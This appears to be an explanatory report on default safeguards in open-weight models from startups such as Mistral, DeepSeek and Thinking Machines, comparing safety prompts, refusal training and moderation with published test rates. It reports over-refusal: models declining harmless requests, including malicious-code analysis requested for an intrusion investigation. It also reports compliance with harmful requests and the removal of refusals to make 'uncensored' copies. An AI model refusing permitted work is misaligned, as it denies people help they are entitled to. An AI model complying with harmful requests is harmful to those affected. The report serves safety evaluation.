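# Default guardrails in open-weight AI models from startups

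## What is a lightly moderated open-weight release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, form a very large file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025 takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has.

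Guardrails are the safeguards, inside a model or around it, that prevent harmful answers. A company that runs its own chatbot usually combines several. In a lightly moderated release, the company publishes the model's weights with few guardrails built in and leaves the rest to whoever runs the model.

Developers, the companies that train models and publish their weights, usually work in two stages. They first train a base model on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. If given a question, a base model may answer it or add three more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then train the model further, on sample answers and people's ratings of its answers, to produce an instruct model, which responds to requests. Any training to decline requests normally happens in this second stage, which a base model has not been through. By default, meaning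 when the person running it adds no safeguard, a base model continues a harmful text much as it continues any other.

Developers generally publish the weights but withhold the training code and data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so most of these releases are not open source as programmers use the term.

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can alter or withdraw it. Once people download an open-weight model, the developer loses that control over their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight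 models, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a public library of models. Hugging Face could take the file down, but the downloaded copies would remain.

### Developer, host, deployer, user

Other companies may come between the developer and the person typing a message. A host runs the model on its own servers and sells access. A deployer builds the model into a product, such as a homework helper or a customer-service assistant. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds the adapter, who trains a published model further and passes it on.

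One company or person can fill several of these roles. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, can keep selling subscriptions and access to its servers after publishing a model's weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A person who downloads a model to a laptop and chats with it is host, deployer and user at once, so nobody else can add a guardrail.

### Where a safeguard can sit

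The earliest safeguard a developer can add is to filter the training data, removing text on a dangerous subject such as the biology of pathogens before training begins. Only the developer can do this, and the effect remains when others download the weights. A later user can't recover knowledge the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes experiments that the government institute ran with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile retraining as defences added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly treats data curation as a state-of-the-art method for models that other people will modify.

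That result does not carry over to every model or every harm. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. They conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering but does not produce durable safeguards against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. This limit matters for everyday misuse because a model needs no specialist knowledge to write a threatening letter, so there is no obvious body of text to remove to prevent it.

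The next layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. The developer decides how much of it to do. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice. The refusal behavior comes with the released weights, but people can remove it cheaply, and deployers can damage it by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of data, weakened a model's safeguards even when the data were harmless. The American startup Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models in 2026, concludes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a developer cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. Refusals still matter a good deal in ordinary use because many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them.

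Safety training and filtered training data both continue to apply after a model is released. Tse and colleagues write at one point that only safety training does, but their chapter on mitigation also counts filtered data and ranks it among the most durable defences available.

A system prompt is text that comes before the user's message and sets out how the model should behave. Whoever runs the model writes it, whether that is the developer in its own app, a host or deployer elsewhere, or the user on a private machine. A developer can publish a recommended safety prompt alongside the weights, as the Paris startup Mistral AI has done, but people who download the model don't have to use it. The downloaded weights do retain any training that makes the model follow system prompts. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system instructions over the deployer's, and the deployer's over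 the user's, when they conflict. If the system prompt is empty, however, the model has no system instructions to prioritize.

Moderation classifiers are separate models that score incoming messages or outgoing answers for harmful content, so that the surrounding software can block the worst. The host or the deployer runs them. Developers can offer a classifier as a paid service or a separate download, but it is not part of the model's weights, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The UK AI Security Institute agrees, but says they still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated abusers, and give deployers something to build on.

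The outermost layer is accounts and logs. A host can check who its customers are, log their requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These measures work only if requests pass through the host's servers. Tse and colleagues single out this dependence as the point where risk management for closed models fails for open ones, because identity checks, filters and usage monitoring all assume that the developer controls the interface between the user and the model.

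### One request in three places

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. It is a convenient example because the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes both the model and the safeguards around the official service. Suppose someone asks the model for help with an online fraud.

DeepSeek's own chat service relies first on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. If the model answers anyway, the service checks the user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, for review against written safety standards, including one on online fraud. The service can retract the answer based on that review. A harmful message that contains none of the listed words is not reviewed. Even so, DeepSeek found that the full system made its service considerably safer, especially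 against deliberate attempts to bypass the model's refusals.

If the same person sends the same request to a third-party host, the model has the same weights and therefore the same refusal training, but the request no longer passes through DeepSeek's keyword list or reviewing model. DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar system, but hosts do not have to, and a user cannot tell from the model's name whether a host has done so. The host does have accounts and can keep logs. However, if the request comes through a deployer's app, the host may know only the deployer's identity, and the deployer may be the only one who knows the person's.

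On a private machine, only the model handles the request. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, observes that private copies have no account to close and no log for anyone to inspect. Whether the person gets help with the fraud depends almost entirely on how much refusal training DeepSeek did and whether anyone has since undone it.

| Safeguard | Travels with the weights? | Developer's own app | Third-party host | Private copy |
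|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Present, if the developer filtered | Same | Same |
| Refusal training | Yes, but others can remove it | Present, if the developer did any | Same, unless the host runs a modified copy | Same, unless the user runs a modified copy |
| System prompt | No | The developer writes it | The host or deployer writes it, or leaves it blank | The user writes it, or leaves it blank |
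| Moderation classifier | No | The developer runs it | Only if the host or deployer adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| Accounts and logs | No | The developer holds them | The host or deployer holds them | None |

OpenAI acknowledged this division by calling its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card". It reasoned that other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

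### What makes a release lightly moderated

"Lightly moderated" is a loose label, and it admits of degrees. Four features mark such a release, and an outsider can check for all of them:

- The developer has done little refusal training, so that the model answers many plainly harmful requests when it runs without a system prompt.
- Such safeguards as the developer offers stay off until someone switches them on.
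- Moderation comes separately, as a paid service or another model to download.
- The developer has published little or no safety testing.

Whether an open-weight release counts as lightly moderated depends mainly on how much refusal training the model received and on published tests. Optional safeguards and separate moderation are weaker evidence than they seem, because even cautious open-weight releases leave most protections outside the model to other people. No developer can put an account check inside a file of weights, and OpenAI warns businesses that they may need to add safeguards to gpt-oss to match the protection around its hosted models.

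Startups can avoid light moderation. Before Thinking Machines published its Inkling models, it ran its own tests for a broad range of harms and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions that comply with harmful requests, to see how dangerous the models would be without their refusals. It judged that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company was assessing its own product, but outsiders can read what it tested and dispute its conclusion.

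Refusal training can leave a model answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, and testers measure both failures. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial test prompts that draw a harmful answer. It depends on how many tries the tester allows and how the answers are judged. In one benchmark, DeepSeek's researchers replaced the judging model after a smaller one gave unreliable results. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that in the summer of 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some malicious code for Hugging Face, which was investigating an intrusion into its own platform.

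Lightly moderated releases are easy to confuse with "uncensored" models, which third parties make by removing the refusals from a published model. Casper and colleagues put the number of uncensored text models in the thousands. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Overall, the models refused outright 57 percent of the time, but the two uncensored models among them complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Those two rates describe modified copies. Test results are evidence about a developer's defaults only if the tester ran the file that the developer published, and a model's name on a download page is not enough to confirm this.

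A closed model with permissive rules may answer a request the same way as a lightly moderated open-weight model, but its developer still controls the accounts and logs and can quickly tighten the rules for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a stricter version, but users who prefer the old one can keep using it.

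## Which startups have released such models, and how have their defaults changed?

The best-known lightly moderated release is Mistral 7B, the first model from Mistral AI, a Paris startup that former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded a few months earlier. The company raised €105 million four weeks after launching and days after hiring its first employee, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

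### The release of Mistral 7B

In the last week of September 2023, Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B by posting a magnet link on Twitter without explanation. File-sharing software uses a magnet link to find a file on the computers of people who already have a copy. As 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* pointed out, nobody could delete or change the file while even one person kept sharing it.

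Mistral released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and said people could use it without restrictions. The launch post, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), compares the model with Meta's Llama 2 on commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics and code, but includes no test of how the model handles harmful requests.

Mistral published a base model and an instruct model, which it made by training the base model further on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face. The company released the instruct model to demonstrate how easily others could adapt the base model. It reported the instruct model's performance as a chatbot but described no refusal training.

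Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled the model's answers to 178 questions. 404 Media reported, based on those answers and its own testing, that the model would readily discuss the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for suicide, murder and obtaining illegal drugs. 404 Media did not report how many of the 178 answers were harmful.

Röttger mainly objected to Mistral's lack of disclosure. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that if it wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start. He thought a well-funded company releasing a model that many people would use had a responsibility to be open about safety, or the lack of it. Mistral had also presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, and Röttger noted that safety was a key design principle for Llama 2.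 Businesses comparing the two models using Mistral's published results would not have learned of this difference.

Mistral later added a notice to the release page acknowledging that the instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and saying it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. 404 Media found from an archived copy of the company's website that Mistral added the notice at some point after Röttger posted about the answers. The company added a similar notice on Hugging Face. The launch post now includes the notice but still carries its original date, 27 September, so a reader today could easily think the warning had always been there. Anyone who had already downloaded the file would have seen the warning only by going back to the website.

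In the *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1*, Mistral AI writes that the model is a pretrained base model and "therefore" has no moderation mechanisms. That is a reasonable explanation for a base model, although a developer can still filter the training data. It does not explain why the instruct model also lacks them, since Mistral trained that model to answer requests and could have trained it to decline some.

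Mistral 7B did refuse some requests. In 404 Media's tests, it answered a question about attacking someone in the street but refused one about domestic violence and suggested a therapist. It argued against excluding Jewish people from universities, but gave detailed reasons when asked about the benefits of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars. The refusals may have come from the public instruction data, since such datasets often contain other chatbots' answers, including refusals. They were of little use to a deployer, who could not rely on them for protection or assume that the model would answer everything.

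Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch said at a Sifted conference in early October that releasing the model this way "was not a mistake." He argued that the best route to safety was a model that could answer any prompt, which developers would then instruct on what it could and could not answer. He added that companies like Mistral should provide the tools for doing so, though the launch post had offered none. Stricter defaults were already possible in 2023. Sifted reported that Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard all refused a question about making a weapon that Mistral 7B would answer in detail.

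Mistral also argued more broadly that releasing weights reduces misuse. Its second launch-day post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI". The company said that public institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws and detect bad uses, and that these models were the best hope for spotting machine-written misinformation. It added that application developers could set their own guardrails and editorial tone instead of accepting a provider's.

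Röttger's list gives the auditing argument some support, since an outsider found the problem within days and published it. But he could have put the same 178 questions to a closed chatbot. Open weights also let outsiders look inside the model and keep testing a version that never changes, though the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. Mistral gave no evidence for its prediction about misinformation.

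### Mistral's defaults after 2023

Mistral released its next open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, in much the same way. The company posted a bare torrent link on 8 December and published a full description three days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Mixtral of experts* (2023). This time the description, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), included a warning from the outset. It said that developers could use a prompt to ban some outputs, and linked to an example. Without such a prompt, it said, "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given."

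The same post shows that Mistral could have done more. It used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, to make Mixtral's instruct version follow instructions carefully. Mistral noted that preference training could also moderate outputs, but left that to others. A developer already using this training can add examples in which the better answer is a refusal, so Mixtral's lack of refusals looks like a decision about what the model was for.

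Mistral published results from two tests related to safety. One checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions, and the other measures the tone of its writing about different groups of people. Mistral found that its base model showed less bias than Llama 2 on the first test and a more positive tone on the second. It tested the base model to find flaws that later training might correct. Neither test measures compliance with harmful requests, and the early public evidence on that was thin. VentureBeat's *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance* quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that Mixtral seemingly had "no safety guardrails". That was a user's impression, though it agrees with Mistral's own warning.

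Mistral AI reused the 2023 notice for later releases. Its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*, for a later version of Mistral 7B, repeats the notice almost word for word, including the invitation to the community. Mistral AI's listing for Mixtral in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v01*, does the same and calls the instruct model "a quick demonstration". The phrase fits Mixtral badly, because Mistral had advertised the same model as the best open-source one available.

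By 2026, Mistral was supplying more safeguards alongside its weights. The sample code in its March model card, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, downloads a system prompt from the same online folder as the model. Developers who copy the code start with Mistral's prompt in place, while those who write their own have to fetch it deliberately. This is a small change, but it reverses the default for the many people who begin with the sample code.

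In August, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced a moderation classifier for text and images that anyone can download. The deployer writes a yes-or-no question about the content, and the classifier returns a score. Mistral already sold a moderation service that runs on its own servers. With Shieldstral, a deployer can screen messages without sending them to Mistral, which matters to a hospital or bank that chose open weights to keep its data in-house. The deployer still has to install the classifier, write the policy and decide which scores to block.

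In 2023, Mistral asked the community to help add guardrails to its model. In October 2026, it said in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* that Mistral Large 4 had "built-in guardrails" against malicious cyber requests.

### What Mistral has said about filtering its data

Filtering harmful material out of the training data would be the most durable of these safeguards, and Mistral has disclosed the least about it. In 2023 the company mentioned a "most sophisticated data processing pipeline" behind Mistral 7B and said it had trained Mixtral on data from the open web, but it did not list what it removed.

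Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on how much they disclose in an annual index. In Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which covers the 2025 model Mistral Medium 3, the company scores zero for disclosing how it processes its training data, for what purpose and by what technique. The assessors quote a Mistral help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." On that page, Mistral also describes its datasets and training methods as proprietary.

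The report contains equally little information about safety testing. The assessors found no published evaluation of the model's risks, no named outside testers, no account of safety measures added during training and no level of risk that would stop a release. Mistral did publish scores on more than a dozen tests of the model's abilities, and it earned a point for describing how it protects the weights from theft. The assessors also found a commitment to test models throughout development for their capacity to produce child sexual exploitation material, and to use the findings in training. They gave no credit for it because Mistral had not described any specific measure.

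Mistral Medium 3 is a closed model, so these scores are evidence about the company's disclosure habits, not the defaults of its open weights. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, while the index's staff compiled those on Mistral, DeepSeek and four others. A zero for Mistral therefore means that the staff found no adequate public statement. Mistral may filter its data for harmful content without disclosing it, but a deployer has no way to know and cannot safely count on it.

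Secrecy of this kind was common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that transparency had declined across the industry since the previous edition.

### DeepSeek and Thinking Machines

DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have both documented more about their defaults than Mistral did in its early years. DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 model, to refuse harmful requests, and its paper reports safety results with and without the company's own filter. The difference shows roughly how much protection users lose when they run the downloaded weights without the filter. Mistral gave no such comparison for Mistral 7B or Mixtral.

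Thinking Machines, which had the advantage of starting late, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026). Two weeks later it published the weights of Inkling-Small, which is about a quarter of the size (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). Its own tests covered dangerous technical knowledge, direct requests for harmful content, and misuse of the models as agents that operate software. One set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, across text, images and audio. Such pairs can show whether a model scores well only because it refuses anything that sounds alarming.

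The four outside organisations divided the remaining work. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. Thinking Machines reported that none of them found the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models, and that the capability tests found no meaningful increase in real-world risk.

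That standard is relative, so if existing models refuse too little, a new one can match them and still refuse too little. The company reasons that a person determined to do harm could already download an equivalent model. This is a sensible way to judge the added danger from rare, expert misuse, but it is less helpful to a school or small business that wants to know how the model will respond to its users, because the absolute refusal rate matters to them.

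The table sets out what each developer disclosed about its open-weight model.

| Model and date | Refusal training disclosed | Safeguards supplied separately | Safety results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | None | None at launch | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | None; Mistral warned that the model follows any instruction | Example of a safety prompt | Two bias tests, on the base model |
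| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes | Advice to hosts on building a filter | Yes, with and without DeepSeek's own filter |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Yes, and the company also tested versions trained to comply | None described with the test results | Summary of internal tests and of four outside ones |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Built-in guardrails against malicious cyber requests | Shieldstral and a hosted moderation service | Refusal rate for malicious cyber requests |

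### Filters that stay on the developer's servers

All three companies have kept some protections on their own servers. The best described are the keyword list and reviewing model that DeepSeek uses in its chat service.

Mistral's terms of service, which Stanford CRFM quotes, refer to "automated moderation" of its hosted products. Mistral may use flagged messages to enforce its rules and to train its models, even if it would otherwise exclude that customer's data from training. Harmful requests to a model running on a private machine don't go through this moderation, so Mistral doesn't use them for either purpose.

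Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 on its own servers for several weeks before publishing the weights. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* said that selected security companies, partners and state authorities would meanwhile test the same model with "reduced moderation". The public version must therefore have had restrictions that Mistral could relax for chosen customers. Mistral did not specify which of these restrictions, if any, it had trained into the weights.

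Thinking Machines has made the hosted period a formal stage of release. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the new model would at first run only on Tinker, the company's platform for using and adapting models. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. On Tinker, customers can train the model on their own data while the company controls access. The delay gives the company a last chance to fix a problem in every copy at once, but a week is not long for that, and some kinds of misuse may appear only after the company no longer controls access.

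### Which companies had tightened their defaults by late 2026

Of the three, Mistral changed its models' default behaviour the most. Its 2023 model, by its developer's account, would follow any instruction. In *Hannibal Mistral*, an informal 2026 test from outside the company, a Mistral model from December 2025 refused 77 percent of plainly harmful requests, and models from March and May 2026 refused 93 to 97 percent. The test used only 30 requests, so the difference comes down to five or six answers, but Mistral's own testing also found a high refusal rate, with Mistral Large 4 refusing 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests. Mistral has been slower to change what it discloses. Deployers cannot use a refusal rate for cyber requests to judge how a model handles self-harm, harassment or fraud.

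Thinking Machines has tightened its release procedure. It published Inkling's weights on launch day but held back those of Inkling 2 Small for further testing. Its models had refusal training and outside tests from the start, so the company did not move away from a permissive default.

There is no comparable sign that DeepSeek has tightened its defaults. In an October comparison by Mistral, a competitor, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 51 percent of malicious cyber requests, the lowest rate among the six models listed. This suggests that DeepSeek's default was still permissive in that area in late 2026. But the test covered only one kind of request and did not include R1, so it cannot show whether the company had loosened its safeguards since R1 or left them unchanged.

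## How well does an optional safety prompt work?

In October 2023, Arthur Mensch argued that developers should tell a model what not to answer. Mistral's first tool for this was a 26-word safety prompt, which customers using the company's own servers could switch on with the safe_prompt option. Outside researchers who tried the prompt on Mistral 7B in 2023 and early 2024 found that it prevented most but not all harmful answers. It also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

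### How safe_prompt worked

A program that uses one of Mistral's hosted models sends settings along with the user's message. One of these settings was safe_prompt, a true-or-false flag that was off by default, according to Mistral's developer documentation. If the deployer turned it on, Mistral's server put a fixed instruction, which the user did not see, before the conversation it sent to the model.

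The instruction in Mistral's *Safe Prompt* is to be caring, respectful and truthful, and as useful as possible while staying safe. Replies should also be fair and positive, with no harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. The instruction doesn't list any forbidden subjects or mention refusing, so the model has to infer which requests it covers.

Mistral wrote the prompt shortly after Paul Röttger and his co-authors sent the company examples of the model's unsafe answers. Mistral has since deprecated safe_prompt and now recommends configurable guardrails, which screen requests with a separate classifier.

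A short instruction can change a model's answers because the model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including text the user never sees. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested two explanations of what a safety prompt does. The prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests, or it might make the model more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful.

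The researchers put 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions to eight small open-weight models. The two sets had similar lengths and used the same verbs, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by their form. The researchers then examined each model's internal state just before it began to answer. Without a safety prompt, harmful and harmless questions fell into largely separate groups. Adding one tended to shift both groups in the direction associated with refusal, but did not separate them noticeably further.

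This supports the second explanation and suggests why safety prompts have a drawback. If a prompt makes the model more likely to refuse all requests, the model will refuse some harmless ones too. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) likewise reports that system prompts stressing safety made over-refusal worse, although the models still did not refuse every request.

Mistral's server added the safety prompt, so someone who runs a downloaded copy of Mistral 7B has no flag to turn it on. The model runs without the prompt unless they add the same text in their own software.

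### How many harmful requests still got through

In its 2023 paper on Mistral 7B, Mistral AI reported that the instruct model declined all 175 unsafe requests when given the safety prompt. The company gave no figure for the same requests without the prompt, so the result does not show how many of the refusals were due to it.

Mistral measured the safety prompt's effect on the general quality of answers using MT-Bench, a test that scores a chatbot's replies out of ten. The model scored 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's safety prompt and 6.38 with the longer one that Meta had written for Llama 2. Mistral's prompt lowered the score by about 4%, a little over half as much as Meta's. The loss was small, but it mattered for Mistral's advertising, which presented the model as better than the larger Llama 2 13B Chat. That model had an official score of 6.65, and Mistral 7B fell just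 below it with the safety prompt on.

Outside researchers found more failures. For *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 short English requests that almost any model should refuse, 20 in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; fraud; and child abuse. They gave the requests to 15 models, 11 open and 4 closed, once without a system prompt and once with Mistral's safety prompt. Three trained annotators judged each of the 3,000 answers, and all three agreed on 92% of them.

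The prompt reduced the share of Mistral 7B's answers that were unsafe from 49% to 10%. Without it, the rate ranged from 35% for child abuse to 65% for fraud. The 49% figure comes from the paper's table of results, but the passage describing the improvement gives 46%. The table's figure is probably right, since the rates for its five areas average 49%. With either figure, the prompt removed nearly four-fifths of the unsafe answers.

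The prompt helped less on average across all 15 models, reducing unsafe answers from 25% to 16%. Wizard-Mega, another open model, improved about as much as Mistral 7B, from 50% to 15%, but Dolly v2 got slightly worse, from 69% to 73%. That change of four answers in a hundred may be chance, but the prompt clearly didn't help Dolly v2. Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers even without the prompt, so it had no room to improve.

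The gap between Mistral's perfect score and the 10% failure rate is too large to plausibly be luck. A model that failed on one request in ten would have about a one in 100 million chance of refusing 175 in a row. The requests probably differed in difficulty, and the two teams may have judged answers differently. The input format may also have mattered. To treat all 15 models alike, Vidgen and colleagues put plain-text labels before the safety prompt and the user's message instead of using each model's own format. The prompt might have worked better in the format Mistral intended, but the result is still relevant to the deployers who take similar shortcuts.

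Zheng and colleagues found an even higher failure rate. In their test, the first version of Mistral 7B complied with 65% of harmful questions without a safety prompt and 31% with Mistral's. Differences in method may partly explain the gap, since Zheng and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question at a setting that lets answers vary, while Vidgen and colleagues took one answer at a setting that allows almost no variation.

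The wording of the prompt mattered too. Llama 2's prompt brought the same model down to 20%, while a shortened version lowered it only to 55%. On this evidence, Mistral's prompt protected less than Llama 2's but did less damage to the quality of ordinary answers.

Training made at least as much difference as the prompt. The second version of Mistral 7B Instruct complied with 27% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, slightly fewer than the first version did with one. Adding Mistral's prompt cut that to 5%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) later found that the third version accepted 28% of a different set of unsafe requests without a prompt. The 2023 notice, which Mistral kept on the third version's model card, was a poor guide to the later versions, which had clearly learned to refuse many harmful requests.

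Zhang and colleagues also tried two other safety prompts on the third version. Self-Reminder left the acceptance rate almost unchanged, at 27.8%. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to rank safety above helpfulness, cut it to 10.6% but also reduced accuracy on multiple-choice health questions from 42% to 16%. A deployer therefore has to test a safety prompt on the exact model and on the work the model will do.

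### Harmless requests that the prompt blocked

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also measures over-refusal, by combining 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones that use similar words. The safe requests include questions about how to gut a fish, where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests are independent of Mistral but not of each other, since Röttger, Kirk and Vidgen worked on both.

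The researchers sorted the answers by hand into full refusals, full compliance and partial refusals. A partial refusal might decline a question and then answer it anyway. The table gives the results for the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Type of answer | Safe requests, no prompt | Safe requests, with prompt | Unsafe requests, no prompt | Unsafe requests, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
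| Full refusal | 0.8% | 9.6% | 23.5% | 87.5% |
| Partial refusal | 0.8% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 9% |
| Full compliance | 98.4% | 81.2% | 64% | 3.5% |

The prompt cut full compliance with unsafe requests from 128 cases to 7. In those 7 cases, the model gave instructions for theft and fraud, and argued for discrimination against transgender and disabled people. The prompt also caused 22 more full refusals and 21 more partial refusals among the 250 safe requests.

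The extra refusals came mostly from a few kinds of question. With the prompt on, the model still answered every question about a historical event and every request to define a sensitive term. But it fully refused 28% of questions that used violent words in an obviously safe setting, such as a film or a game. It also hedged on many questions about private details of fictional characters, which few real users would ask.

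Röttger and colleagues suggest that models react to alarming words regardless of the rest of the sentence. The prompt seemed to trigger this reaction unevenly. For example, the model refused to justify discrimination against Roma or non-binary people but complied with nearly identical requests about other groups. The researchers called system prompts "a crude and inconsistent method" of steering the models they tested.

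Mistral had noticed the problem of alarming words. Its paper shows the model, with the safety prompt on, correctly explaining how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2, with its own safety prompt, refused the same question. XSTest partly supports this comparison in Mistral's favour, since Llama 2 with its prompt fully refused 38% of the safe requests. But Mistral 7B also refused other questions like the Linux one, which a single well-chosen example could not have revealed.

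In 2023, OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe requests and 97.5% of the unsafe ones. It did better than the prompted Mistral 7B on both counts, so a model could refuse more unsafe requests without refusing more safe ones. But GPT-4 was also far more capable, and the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from safety training.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 requests

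Suppose a service built on the first version of Mistral 7B receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are harmless.

At the rates from SimpleSafetyTests, the service gives 49 unsafe answers without the prompt and 10 with it, so the prompt prevents 39. If the starting rate was 46%, the prompt prevents 36. At the rates from XSTest, the model fully answers 64 harmful requests without the prompt and 3 or 4 with it, so the prompt prevents about 60 full answers.

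At XSTest's rates, the service fully refuses 79 of the harmless requests without the prompt and 950 with it. Partial refusals rise from 79 to 911. For each unsafe answer it prevents, the service refuses between 14 and 24 more harmless requests. With the prompt on, about 92% of all full refusals are of harmless requests, because these outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, even though the prompted model is nine times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one.

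The figure of 871 is almost certainly too high for a real service, because XSTest's safe questions are designed to look dangerous and most ordinary questions don't. If only a tenth of the harmless requests resembled those in XSTest, and the prompt had no effect on the rest, the increase would be about 87. Zheng and colleagues tested the same model with Mistral's prompt on harmless questions that shared verbs with the harmful ones but were otherwise ordinary, and it refused none of them.

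Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of traffic using the third version of the model and the PriorityGoal prompt. On XSTest's safe questions, the prompt raised full refusals from 0.4% to 6%. On ordinary requests from real users, they fell from 2% to zero. PriorityGoal differs from Mistral's prompt, so these rates can't simply replace those in the example. But they show that a deployer can't estimate everyday over-refusal from XSTest alone.

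How often the prompt makes a model refuse harmless questions therefore depends on the service. A recipe site would rarely receive questions that sound violent. A service for crime novelists would receive many, so its users would meet many more refusals. Unsafe answers can also do more harm than needless refusals. A novelist can rephrase a question, but unsafe advice to someone considering suicide may do irreversible harm. Röttger and colleagues thought it reasonable for many services to accept some over-refusal in return for much greater safety.

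The prompt alone is also weak protection for a large service. If 1% of a million requests were harmful and the model failed on those at the 10% rate from SimpleSafetyTests, it would still give 1,000 unsafe answers.

### Cohere's selectable safety modes

In August 2024, Cohere, a Canadian startup that sells language models to businesses, announced two levels of caution in *Introducing Safety Modes*. Cohere turned one of them on by default, whereas Mistral had offered a single instruction that was off unless the customer asked for it.

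The default is contextual mode. According to Cohere's *Safety Modes*, the model may discuss violence, hate, misinformation and sex for information or in creative work, but it should not provide anything that could lead to harm. In strict mode it should refuse all such content, avoid swearing and give no instructions for illegal or regulated activities. Both modes prohibit material that sexually exploits children. In Cohere's example, a user asks for a gory account of how people died of the plague, and the model answers in contextual mode but refuses in strict mode.

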